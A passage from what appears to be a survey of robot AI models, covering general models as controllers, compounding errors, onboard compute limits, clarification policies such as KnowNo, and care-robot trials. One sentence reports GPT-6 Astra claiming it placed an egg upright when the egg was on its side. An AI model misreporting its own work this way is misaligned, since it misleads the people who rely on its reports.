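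In the charger test on a real robot, earlier training on robot data made up for most of the difference in model size. The largest model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the smallest in 4. A version built on π0.5, which has only about 3 billion parameters but had already trained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded in 8. When the researchers moved the charger or the socket beyond most of the training positions, the largest model succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, the π0.5 version in 7 and the smallest in 5.

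The largest model needed four data-centre GPUs to reach its 216 ms latency, while the others needed one each. It was still the quickest of the three at the charger task and spent less time fumbling at the socket. Its successful trials took a median of 114 seconds, compared with 132 for π0.5.

### General AI models as robot controllers

Since September 2026, many researchers have tried skipping robot training. In HexaShell, GPT-6 Astra controls robot arms by writing short programs. In other systems, a general model outputs the next movement directly as numbers.

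The Galbot Team, at a Chinese robot company, tested GPT-6 Astra alone and paired with π0.5. In the pairing, π0.5 generates a sequence of movements, and GPT-6 Astra accepts it or replaces it with a short correction. On ten simple tasks in the RoboLab simulator, GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, the pair in 46, and π0.5 alone in 18.

Results were different on the harder RoboDojo tasks, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 26% of trials alone and 48% with π0.5. The published results for π0.5 alone come to about 16% on the same tasks, but the team had deliberately chosen mostly tasks on which π0.5 was weak. The table gives scores out of 100, with partial credit, for some of these tasks.

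| RoboDojo task | π0.5 alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify objects by a spoken-style instruction | 0.6 | 60 | 38 |
| Classify objects | 24.7 | 100 | 71 |
| Put bottles in a bin | 79.9 | 36 | 100 |
| Fold clothes | 29.1 | 40 | 100 |

GPT-6 Astra was far better when the hard part was understanding the task, while π0.5 was better at handling bottles repetitively. When the two worked together, π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements, and a few well-timed corrections from GPT-6 Astra tripled π0.5's success rate.

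General models do worst when they have to coordinate many joints quickly. With robot hands, GPT-6 Astra scored 16.6 alone, π0.5 scored 44.2 and the two together scored 61.6. When GPT-6 Astra had to specify the body movements for walking an obstacle course, it failed all five attempts. In Anthropic's tests, general models also mostly failed when they drove the joints directly, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

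Progress has been very fast. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The rooms and lighting were new, but the models had already practised the tasks.

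Tests on real robots show the same trend, with lower scores. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on a test by XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, with 16 tasks on two-armed robots and 30 trials of each. GPT-6 Astra had averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%. It was the first model in this test to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 valid trials.

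By late November, general models held the top two places in an index of robot benchmarks, ahead of dedicated robot models, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). But Playground, whose business is evaluating robot policies, also found that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Speed is the main practical obstacle. In the Galbot Team's walking test, 30 seconds of movement took 250 requests to GPT-6 Astra, averaging about 40 seconds each. The simulator was paused during these requests, for nearly three hours in total. A RoboDojo trial used about 23 million tokens when GPT-6 Astra worked alone and 12 million when it worked with π0.5.

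The models also differ in how well they learn while attempting a task. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 18 handling tasks, with a fixed number of attempts. Models with similar averages on public benchmarks differed widely in how often they succeeded on the first attempt and how much they improved after a failure. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a model will adapt to a new task.

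The two routes are likely to merge. The partnership uses a general model as a supervisor, while ScaleVLA builds a large model's knowledge into a fast policy. ScaleVLA gives up the written reasoning but answers in a fifth of a second instead of 40 seconds, so a robot using it could detect a sliding plate's next movement far sooner. Supervision seems better suited to unfamiliar tasks, where a pause to think does less harm than a mistake.

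### How these models fail

A small mistake can put the robot in a situation that its demonstrations didn't cover, where a second mistake is more likely. This is the compounding error problem. Suppose a chore takes 100 decisions, and the robot has a 0.1% chance of error at each one while the scene resembles its training data. If it recovers from every error immediately, it makes 0.1 errors per chore on average. If the first error leaves it lost and every later decision is wrong too, the average is:

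Σ (1 − 0.999^t), for t from 1 to 100 ≈ 4.9

Doubling the length of the chore doubles the first figure to 0.2 but raises the second to about 19. Long chores are therefore much harder than short ones for a robot that can't recover.

Action chunks help by reducing the number of decisions. A one-minute task at 50 commands a second takes 3,000 commands, but only 120 decisions if the robot uses 25 commands from each chunk. But using chunks also makes the robot slower to react to changes. Training on failures and human corrections also helps, by showing the model how to recover from errors.

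Robots also forget what they have done. A policy that receives only the current image can't determine whether the robot has already salted the soup. On RoboDojo, Xiaomi's model ran without earlier images and succeeded in 6.6% of the memory trials. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which has a built-in memory, reached 12.1%, even though Xiaomi's model beat it in the other four categories. π0.7 can use six earlier frames, one second apart, which is enough to follow three mugs as someone swaps them. That history is far too short for a ten-minute chore, so the robot also needs a written record of the steps it has finished.

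Robots often misread instructions because of patterns in their training data. If every demonstration in a kitchen shows the same chore, a model can learn to do that chore regardless of the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking robots to put the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the rubbish bin. Earlier models tended to sort the items the usual way, while π0.7 followed the instruction much more often. In another test, π0.7 had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the reverse. It needed the goal pictures for this, which suggests that words alone weren't enough to override what it had learned.

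Finally, a robot can fail to notice a mistake or to fix it. In the Galbot Team's tests with robot hands, GPT-6 Astra sometimes pushed an object away as the fingers closed. When an object fell into an unusual position, π0.5 often proposed no useful movement, and GPT-6 Astra couldn't always find a new grip. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra reported placing an egg upright when the egg was lying on its side. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also lists recovery from failure among the main remaining problems, now that general models with good tools and enough time can get near-perfect scores on many separate benchmarks.

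## Running the model on the robot's own computer

In a laboratory, a policy can run on a rack of graphics processors (GPUs). A home robot has to carry its computer and the battery that powers it, or depend on a network connection to a bigger computer.

### Why some computing has to happen on board

Balance and contact need the fastest corrections. In Helix 02, Figure added a small network underneath the policy that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) models robot computing with a Wi-Fi 6 delay of about 3.5 ms each way. At that speed, a round trip would take seven of the small network's cycles, and over 4G it would take 50.

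Losing the connection is worse. If a robot whose centre of mass is 1 m above its ankles leans by 1 degree and nothing corrects it, the lean grows to about 2.5 degrees after half a second and 11 degrees after a second.

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds that wireless connections can be patchy and that some camera images are too private to send to a distant server. A household robot's cameras, for example, would record bedrooms, letters and children.

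These reasons don't require the whole model to be on board. Figure's balance network has only 10 million parameters, 500 times fewer than π0.7, so it is easy to run. The larger models that interpret the scene are harder to fit.

### Memory, bandwidth and power

NVIDIA's Jetson modules are the most common robot computers in published tests. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives the specifications of the current top module, the T5000, and the smaller T4000. In July 2026 NVIDIA announced two cheaper Thor modules, the T3000 and T2000, which it plans to release in early 2027. The table also includes the previous-generation Orin and two computers that aren't made specifically for robots.

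| Computer | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | up to 50 W in tests |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W |
| Jetson Thor T4000 | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–70 W |
| Jetson Thor T3000 | 32 GB | 273 GB/s | about half the T5000's |
| Jetson Thor T2000 | 16 GB | – | – |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 45–120 W |
| RTX 4090 (desktop GPU) | 24 GB | about 1,000 GB/s | up to 450 W |

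A model with 5 billion parameters needs 5 GB of memory at one byte per parameter, or 10 GB at the more usual two bytes. Camera images, intermediate results and the operating system also need some memory, but everything fits easily on a T5000 and should fit on a T3000.

At half a byte per parameter, the 552-billion-parameter model behind ScaleVLA needs 276 GB, more than twice the T5000's memory. ScaleVLA runs only the first 20 of the model's 40 language layers, so a robot could leave out the rest. If the two halves are the same size, the first half would still need 138 GB, which is more than the T5000 has.

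Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read from memory, and it often limits speed more than memory size does. To produce an action chunk, the chip has to read the vision-language model's parameters once and the action network's parameters once for each step from noise to movement. For a model the size of π0.7, at one byte per parameter and with five steps, the minimum time on Thor is:

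(4 GB + 5 × 0.86 GB) / 273 GB per second ≈ 30 ms

Faster arithmetic can't reduce this. At two bytes per parameter and ten steps, the minimum is about 92 ms.

*Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) reports that models that write out their reasoning before moving ran only 1.4 times as fast on Thor as on Orin, although Thor has five times the computing power. That speedup is close to the 1.3-fold difference in bandwidth. NVIDIA also expects the T3000 to run many models about as fast as the T5000, although its peak computing power is less than half as high. Bandwidth isn't the only limit, though. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *EagleVLA* that π0.5, which generates movements by flow matching, ran 3.1 times as fast on Thor as on Orin.

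The third limit is power. The humanoid in the earlier battery example used 500 watts on average, so its 2-kilowatt-hour pack lasted a four-hour shift. A T5000 running at its full 130 watts would use 520 watt-hours over that shift, or 26% of the pack. At 40 watts, the T5000 would use 8%, and a T3000 at about 65 watts would use 13%.

If an RTX 4090 at full power replaced the T5000, the robot's total power use would rise from 500 to 820 watts, and its shift would shrink to under two and a half hours. The four H200 GPUs that ran ScaleVLA can draw about 700 watts each. At that rate, they would empty the battery pack in 43 minutes, even if nothing else drew power.

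Nearly all the power a computer uses turns into heat, which a robot has to get rid of through fans or its outer shell. Running the chip at lower power keeps it cooler but makes it slower. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Orin took 1.4 seconds to produce a chunk with π0.5 at 50 watts and 2.3 seconds at 30 watts.

### How fast models run on robot computers

Published times for the same model on the same chip differ by a factor of ten, mostly because of software. The table shows how long π0.5 takes to produce one chunk. *rMuscle* (2026) describes a system that speeds up both the vision-language model and the action network.

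| Computer and software | Time per chunk | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Orin at 50 W | 1,421 ms | Yang and colleagues |
| Thor | 458 ms | Yang and colleagues |
| Thor, before optimisation | 318 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| Thor, with rMuscle | 75 ms | *rMuscle* |
| Thor, fully optimised | 44 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| RTX 4090 | 76 ms | Yang and colleagues |

Xu and colleagues cut the time from 318 to 44 ms by combining many small GPU operations into fewer large ones and storing most parameters in 4 bits. Their test used two camera images and chunks of only ten commands, so the model would run more slowly on a robot with more cameras. Even so, good software can make π0.5 run on Thor roughly as fast as researchers run it on a desktop GPU with unoptimised software.

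Of the 18 open models that Xu and colleagues timed, only two could use the fastest software, and only on NVIDIA's Thor chip. With the best software available for each, the AMD computer took 5.7 to 7.8 times as long as Thor, even though it has almost the same bandwidth. This gives robot makers a strong reason to stay with NVIDIA.

A model's speed can depend more on its design than on its size. Before optimisation, the 18 models took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds on Thor, and the number of parameters explained 9% of the variation. The slowest, VLA-0, outputs movements as text, one token at a time, and needs 208 tokens. GR00T N1.7, which is slightly smaller, uses flow matching and was 53 times as fast.

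Among models of the same design, larger ones still run more slowly. Jiang and colleagues calculated that Thor could run π0, which has 2.7 billion parameters, at most 19 times a second. The limit fell to 3.9 times a second for a similar model with 9.1 billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 16.7 billion. Real systems usually reach about three quarters of such theoretical speeds.

Moving a model onto a robot's computer doesn't necessarily lower its success rate. In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran GR00T N1.7 on part of LIBERO, the simulation benchmark. It succeeded in 197 of 200 trials on Orin and 196 of 200 on a desktop GPU. They also ran an earlier version, GR00T N1.6, on Orin to control a real two-armed robot. Although the model took almost half a second to produce each chunk, the robot put blocks in a box in 18 of 20 trials and sorted a piece of rubbish and a banana in 17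 of 20.

### Pauses, jerks and late reactions

The simplest way to run a policy is to carry out part of a chunk, stop, and wait for the next one. Nguyen and colleagues measured how long an arm waited while putting a cup in a basket, moving for 1.25 seconds at a time. It spent 8% of its time waiting with the fastest of four computers and 73% with the slowest, which took 3.7 seconds to respond. But the number of successes barely changed, from 15 of 20 to 14 of 20. In another test, a two-armed robot still succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 trials with added delays of up to 2 seconds.

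These samples are small, but they suggest that a slow computer mostly just slows the robot down when nothing else in the scene is moving. When objects are moving, it also causes failures. *F2F-AP* (2026) describes robots that kept grasping just beside their target, or overshot it, because they were acting on old images.

A robot can avoid most pauses by computing the next chunk of commands while it carries out the current one. As *When to Switch* (2026) explains, it then pauses only if the current chunk runs out before the next one arrives.

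This can make the movement jerky. If the old chunk moves the gripper past a glass on the left and the new one moves it past on the right, switching halfway sends the arm sideways. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) identifies these jumps as a common problem when chunks overlap.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes real-time chunking, which makes the new chunk continue from the old one. The software works out which commands the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, keeps those fixed and generates the rest to follow them. In 144 simulated trials, *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that this made movements smoother, with a slightly higher success rate.

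Neither method makes the robot react to a change sooner. If the robot starts computing a new chunk as soon as the last one is ready, it takes one to two computing times to react to an event, depending on when the event happens. Unoptimised, π0.5 takes 458 ms to compute a chunk on Thor, so a cup sliding at half a metre a second would travel 23 to 46 cm before the robot responded. At 44 ms, the cup would travel 2 to 4 cm.

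Yang and colleagues reduce the problem by predicting what the scene will look like when the chunk is ready. A 40-million-parameter network predicts this from the movements the robot has already committed to. When the network's confidence is high, the robot skips the large vision-language model and runs only the action network. Together with faster software, this increased the rate of new chunks on Orin almost 15-fold, from 0.7 a second to about ten. The network can't predict surprises, such as a person moving the cup, so the robot still has to look again regularly.

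Longer chunks also compensate for a slow computer, but they can make the robot less reliable. When Nguyen and colleagues had a simulated robot carry out 16 of a small model's commands before looking again, it succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, compared with 19 when it carried out all 50 commands in each chunk. Anyone who claims that a model runs in "real time" should therefore report how often the robot looks, as well as how many commands the model produces per second.

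### Splitting slow decisions from fast ones

The original Helix ran its slow and fast models on two onboard GPUs. The slow model had 7 billion parameters and ran 7 to 9 times a second. It summarised what the robot should do as a list of numbers and stored the list in shared memory. The fast model had 80 million parameters. It read the latest summary along with new camera images and produced movements 200 times a second.

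The split greatly reduces how much memory the chips have to read. At two bytes per parameter, running the 7-billion-parameter slow model eight times a second takes about 112 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and running the fast model 200 times a second takes 32 GB/s. Running the slow model 200 times a second would take 2,800 GB/s, ten times what Thor provides.

The drawback is that the fast model works from slightly outdated instructions and has little general knowledge of its own. It can follow a moving cup because it sees new images, but if someone swaps the cup for a similar one, the robot may keep reaching until the slow model updates the instructions. Figure prepared the fast model for this delay by training it with instructions as old as those it would receive on the robot.

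Splitting a model helps more when the fast part is smaller. Jiang and colleagues calculated that splitting π0 in a similar way on Thor would raise its rate only from 19 to 28 chunks a second, because its action network would still have to run ten steps and process new images each time.

### Compressed, distilled and sparse models

Storing parameters in fewer bits saves memory and bandwidth. Nguyen and colleagues compressed GR00T N1.7 and ran 200 simulated trials of each version. The original succeeded in 196, an 8-bit version in 197 and a 4-bit version in 190. The drop at 4 bits may be due to chance. Another 4-bit version, which also compressed the vision network, succeeded in 195.

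More extreme compression can work on easy tasks. BitVLA stores almost every parameter as −1, 0 or 1, which shrinks its file from 5.6 GB to about 1.3 GB. It succeeded in all 200 simple trials on a Jetson with 8 GB of memory. On longer tasks, however, it succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 89% for GR00T N1.7. The two models also differ in other ways, so the compression may not explain the gap.

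Small numerical differences can also have large effects. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a rounding difference changed where the model located parts of an image, which reversed some commands to the gripper. Correcting the rounding raised the number of successful trials from 2 of 10 to 9 of 10. Developers therefore need to repeat their robot tests after optimising a model, even if its outputs look almost the same.

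Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a large one's outputs. Developers can also train a small model directly, as with *TurboVLA* (2026), which runs 32 times a second on an RTX 4090 and uses less than 1 GB of its memory. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) reports that small models are usually good at single skills, while larger ones do better on long tasks. A distilled model learns only from the situations its developers chose, so it can lack the broad knowledge that makes the large model useful in an unfamiliar home.

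Sparse models keep more of that knowledge by using only some of their parameters for each token. In NVIDIA's tests on Thor, a sparse language model with 30 billion parameters produced text 2.9 times as fast as an ordinary one with 32 billion. But when a model processes hundreds of image tokens at once, different tokens use different parameters, so sparsity reduces bandwidth use by less. The robot also can't predict which parameters it will need, so it has to store all of them, and fitting a very large model on it remains a problem.

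### Using a data centre

A distant computer can be faster than one on board, even counting the network delay. Jiang and colleagues calculated how long a robot would wait for one chunk from π0:

| Where the model runs | Connection | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Thor, on the robot | none | 53 ms |
| Data-centre GPU nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| Data-centre GPU nearby | 5G | 28 ms |
| Data-centre GPU nearby | 4G | 73 ms |
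| Data-centre GPU far away | 4G | 273 ms |

These are best cases, with a steady signal and no queue for the GPU. A robot that relied on a remote GPU would also need an onboard policy that could at least stop it safely when the connection failed.

Sources disagree about splitting one model between the robot and a server. *RoboECC* (2026) argues that robot computers are too slow and that splitting the model is the main practical solution. Jiang and colleagues found that splitting is usually slower than running the whole model on the robot, because the server has to send back a large set of intermediate results. Over 5G, that transfer alone takes about 258 ms.

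The disagreement depends partly on where developers divide the model between the robot and the server. If the server sent only a short summary like the one in Helix, the data would take less than a millisecond to transfer, plus the network's usual delay. For a home robot, it seems better to handle balance and movement on board and have a much larger model elsewhere make decisions every few seconds. GPT-6 Astra already works at about that pace or slower when it supervises π0.5. The owner still has to allow some images to leave the house.

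### Whether computing is the real bottleneck

For chores with objects that stay still, data and hands seem to limit robots more than onboard computing does. A faster chip wouldn't help a gripper peel an orange, for example. Without task notes, HexaShell failed 30% of RoboDojo trials even though the simulation paused while it computed each action. ScaleVLA finished the charger test soonest despite having the slowest responses.

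Computing power matters more when people or objects are moving, and when the robot needs to remember. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a version of π0 that kept 100 past observations could run about eight times a second on Thor, and one that kept 1,000 could run 1.3 times a second. A robot that keeps one observation a second would have 600 by the end of a ten-minute chore, and interpolating between the two estimates suggests it could then make only about two decisions a second. Keeping a written list of finished steps takes much less computation, but the list leaves out details that nobody expected to matter, such as where the robot last saw the lid.

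The hardest limit is on which models a robot's own computer can run at all. Some of the best recent results came from general models that run only in data centres, and the memory bandwidth of robot computers is growing slowly. It rose by a third from Orin, released in 2022, to Thor in 2025, and the T3000 will have no more than Thor. *Characterizing VLA Models* simulated larger models, with up to 100 billion parameters, on hypothetical robot computers with much faster memory, and the models still made well under 10 decisions a second.

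A capable robot may not need such a model on board. Thor can already run a 5-billion-parameter policy fast enough to handle most household objects, and a data centre can make the decisions that allow more time. If that combination works well enough, onboard computing will mainly limit robots in places with poor connections, or in homes whose owners won't share camera images.

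## Teaching the robot to respond to people

A robot with good hands and a fast computer can still put the wrong bowl in the microwave if it misunderstands its owner. To work around people, it has to interpret vague requests, take turns in conversation, follow gaze and gestures, move predictably, keep a suitable distance, hand things over and accept correction, none of which requires a face or a personality.

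### Working out what someone means

Early voice-controlled robots matched speech to a fixed list of commands, such as "bring" followed by the name of a known object. "I'm thirsty" would have failed, because it names neither an action nor an object. A language model can infer that the person probably wants a drink, but the model alone has no information about what is in the kitchen or what the robot can reach.

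SayCan, a Google method from 2022, combines both kinds of information. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, set out its rule for scoring each possible action:

score = P(action fits the request) × P(robot can complete the action)

Suppose fetching water gets 0.5 for fit and 0.9 for feasibility, while fetching juice from a high shelf gets 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying each pair gives 0.45 for the water and 0.08 for the juice, so the robot fetches the water.

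Newer systems use vision-language models, which can process images of the room directly. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a slower process that reasons about which objects would satisfy a request like "I'm thirsty" and a faster one that handles execution as the robot explores.

People also say "take that" and point. Software can estimate where someone is pointing by drawing a line along the arm, or from the eye through the fingertip. But an error of 5 degrees moves the target by 26 cm at a distance of 3 m, enough to confuse two mugs on the same table. The system in *Take That for Me* (2025) therefore combines several cues, and asks the person a question if the object is still unclear. Gaze works in much the same way but is usually less precise, so it is better for telling whether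 someone is talking to the robot than for choosing between mugs.

### Talking, moving and handing things over

In conversation, people typically start to reply about a fifth of a second after the other person stops. Older voice systems waited for a fixed silence, such as 0.7 seconds. A short wait makes the robot interrupt anyone who pauses to think, and a long one slows every exchange. Newer speech models listen continuously and use words and intonation to predict whether the speaker has finished. They can keep waiting after "put the plate in the..." and answer promptly after a complete request. A data centre can handle most of the conversation, but the robot should recognise "stop" on its own computer in case the connection fails.

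Predictable movement matters because people plan around what they expect the robot to do. Suppose two mugs stand 20 cm apart and the robot's hand starts 60 cm away, facing the midpoint. If the hand goes straight to the left mug, it is only about 3 cm left of centre a third of the way there, so a person can't easily tell which mug it is heading for. Roboticists call a movement legible if it reveals the goal early, for example by swinging left first. Planners used to calculate such paths explicitly. A learned policy acquires some of this from human demonstrations, but if it switches plans between action chunks, its movement is hard to read as well as jerky.

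Conventional navigation software keeps a robot at a suitable distance from people by adding a penalty to routes that pass close to them. If a 6 m route passes close to someone and the penalty is equivalent to 3 m, the route counts as 9 m, so the robot takes a 7.5 m detour instead. Developers can now also use recordings of people walking to learn how much distance people prefer.

The simplest way for a robot to hand over an object is to open its gripper after a fixed time, but this drops the object if the person isn't ready. A better method is to measure the load on the gripper. A 300 g mug pulls down with about 3 newtons. When the person has taken half the weight, the reading falls to 1.5 newtons and the robot starts to loosen its grip. Vision models can help by checking that the person is looking and has a free hand, but the final release still depends on sensing force.

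Correcting a robot used to mean pressing a stop button and calling an engineer. A person can now interrupt with "no, the other drawer", and π0.7 learned whole chores from spoken step-by-step instructions. A robot should also remember some corrections. Azeem and colleagues describe work by Wu and others in which a language model turned a few examples of where someone keeps things into general rules for tidying. It is hard to know how far to generalise, since "not that mug" may be a permanent rule or only mean that the mug is dirty today.

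### Deciding when to ask

A robot that never asks will make avoidable mistakes, and one that always asks is barely worth having. It should ask when:

P(wrong guess) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of interrupting

Suppose interrupting someone costs 50 cents in time and annoyance, and bringing the wrong mug costs a dollar. The robot should then ask about the mug only when it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If putting a metal bowl in the microwave would ruin a $150 appliance, it should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.3%. A robot that is 95% sure should therefore fetch the mug without asking, but ask before microwaving the bowl. Before asking, it should consider whether it could find out by taking a closer look, which is usually less trouble than asking.

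The rule needs a trustworthy estimate of the chance of being wrong, and language models are often confidently mistaken. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this in a system called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. It works like this:

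1. The developers collect about 400 example situations and label the correct action in each.
2. For each example, the language model proposes four actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each of the five a probability.
3. The software records an error score for each example, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action.
4. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target of 85%, it takes the score at position 0.85 × 401, rounded up, which is the 341st.
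5. Suppose that score is 0.75. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 25%.
6. If exactly one option is left, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise it asks.

If a person tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", the model might assign a probability of 60% to the plastic bowl and 30% to the metal one. Both are above the 25% threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities were 90% and 5%, it would use the plastic bowl without asking.

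If new situations resemble the examples, the remaining options include the correct one at least 85% of the time on average, however badly calibrated the model is. A worse model just leaves more options, so the robot asks more questions. Ren and colleagues aimed for about 89% so they could be 99% confident that their particular 400 examples would deliver at least 85%.

Researchers tested KnowNo on real robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. A mobile manipulator handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The "simple threshold" method adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total.

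| Test and method | Correct plan | Task finished | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting food, simple threshold | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Office kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, simple threshold | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

Asking questions made the robots much more successful, but they asked very often. A household robot that asked about 67% of its requests would ask about 13 questions a day if it received 20 requests. The researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so the rate in a real home should be lower.

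KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the robot chose correctly in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee also holds only if the robot has identified the objects correctly and the person answers accurately. Because it is an average over all tasks, picking the wrong mug counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Developers could fix this by calibrating dangerous tasks separately, with a much stricter target.

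Later methods address some of these gaps. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has a model score the likely outcomes of actions the robot's policy could take, rather than only written plans. If the instruction is ambiguous, the robot asks a question that lists the options. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes two other approaches. AskToAct trains a model on deliberately incomplete requests so that it learns to notice what is missing. InSpire makes the policy work out where the target is relative to the robot before the robot moves, which can supply missing information without asking the user.

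Better models still need methods for handling vague commands. *CLARA*, published in November 2026, found that vision-language models still overestimate how well they understand such commands. In its user study, clarifying questions brought the results closer to what people intended, but the study evaluated visual results rather than a robot's work in a real home.

### What trials of care robots found

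Most controlled research on how people respond to robots comes from health care, where the robots mainly provide company or therapy. The seal-shaped Paro, for example, reacts to being stroked. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants. Sixteen trials used humanoids such as NAO and Pepper, 11 used Paro and seven used other companion robots.

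The table gives average effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring the robot. The last column gives the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall.

| Outcome | Trials | People | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | Likely range in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety or apathy | 6 | 650 | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 |
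| Agitation | 4 | 484 | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 504 | 0.53 (−0.48 to 1.53) | −1.57 to 2.62 |
| Social and communication skills | 5 | 151 | 0.45 (−0.52 to 1.42) | −1.66 to 2.56 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 461 | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) | −1.11 to 1.47 |

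Only the first result is statistically significant. An effect of 0.44 means that a typical person in the robot group did better than about 67% of the comparison group, which would be worth having. But when Kim and Jeon repeated the analysis leaving out one trial at a time, the result was no longer significant in five of the six cases. They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use.

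Results vary widely between trials. A four-month trial of the Joy for All robot pet in care homes found a large effect of 1.05. A much bigger Australian trial found no significant difference in agitation between residents with Paro and those receiving usual care. In one experiment, healthy children with a robot lost more of their good mood after a stressful event than those without one.

Lasting benefits are also hard to separate from the effects of novelty. Nine of the 34 trials consisted of a single session, which can't distinguish the two. The 19 that lasted ten weeks or more are more useful. A Norwegian trial of Paro in nursing homes still found less agitation and depression at a later follow-up. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* (2025) also reports a medium-sized benefit that lasted. That finding is more optimistic than Kim and Jeon's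 review, which covered a wider range of patients and used a correction that widens the margin of error when there are few trials.

Even a lasting benefit might come from the extra attention rather than the robot. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* examined 16 earlier reviews of robots for people with dementia or milder cognitive problems, all of which compared the robots with usual care. A fairer test would give the comparison group a soft toy or a human visitor for the same amount of time.

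Few of these trials took place where a household robot would work. Only two of Kim and Jeon's 34 were in homes or the community. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 studies, all in real homes and mostly of expensive robots that users had rarely helped to design. Barriers to continued use included unreliable hardware and competition for users' attention. In one study, relatives of two users said the users were less interested in Paro because they preferred to play with their dogs.

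None of the robots in these trials did much physical work, so the trials are weak evidence of how people would respond to a robot that does housework. Attitudes to such a robot may depend mostly on the task. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* surveyed 235 adults online, mainly from the Lisbon area, and found that acceptance varied strongly from task to task.

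### Jibo and Pepper

Companies have already tried selling sociable robots that could do little else. Jibo, a tabletop robot from a company that the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal founded in 2012, couldn't pick anything up. But according to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*, it recognised faces, leaned in when it answered a question and purred when someone patted its head.

Jibo reached its crowdfunding backers in September 2017 and had a list price of $899. By then Amazon was selling its Echo smart speaker, which could also answer questions and play music, for nearly $700 less. The Robot Report found that the company had spent nearly $73 million in funding when it laid off most of its staff in 2018. Jibo sold its assets and closed that November.

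SoftBank's Pepper, a humanoid on a wheeled base, could hold simple conversations and respond to people's apparent emotions, but its hands were mainly for gesturing. SoftBank built about 27,000 and stopped production in 2020.

Many others failed too. *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market* (Bartneck, 2021) lists consumer robots from NEC, Mitsubishi and Bosch. Bartneck thinks Sony's robot dog Aibo is probably the only exception among large companies. Another company, Anki, shut down after reportedly raising more than $180 million (IEEE Spectrum, *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*).

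Delays, high prices and poor speech recognition contributed to these failures, so they don't prove that nobody wants a sociable robot. Today's language models would make Jibo far better company, but they would do the same for a cheap speaker or a phone, so the robot's body still has to be worth its price. Hackaday's *Uncertain Future of Orphaned Jibo Robots Presents Opportunities* (2019) points out that Jibo cost as much as a high-end robot vacuum. People have bought tens of millions of robot vacuums, even though they have almost no social abilities.

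### How much social skill a robot needs

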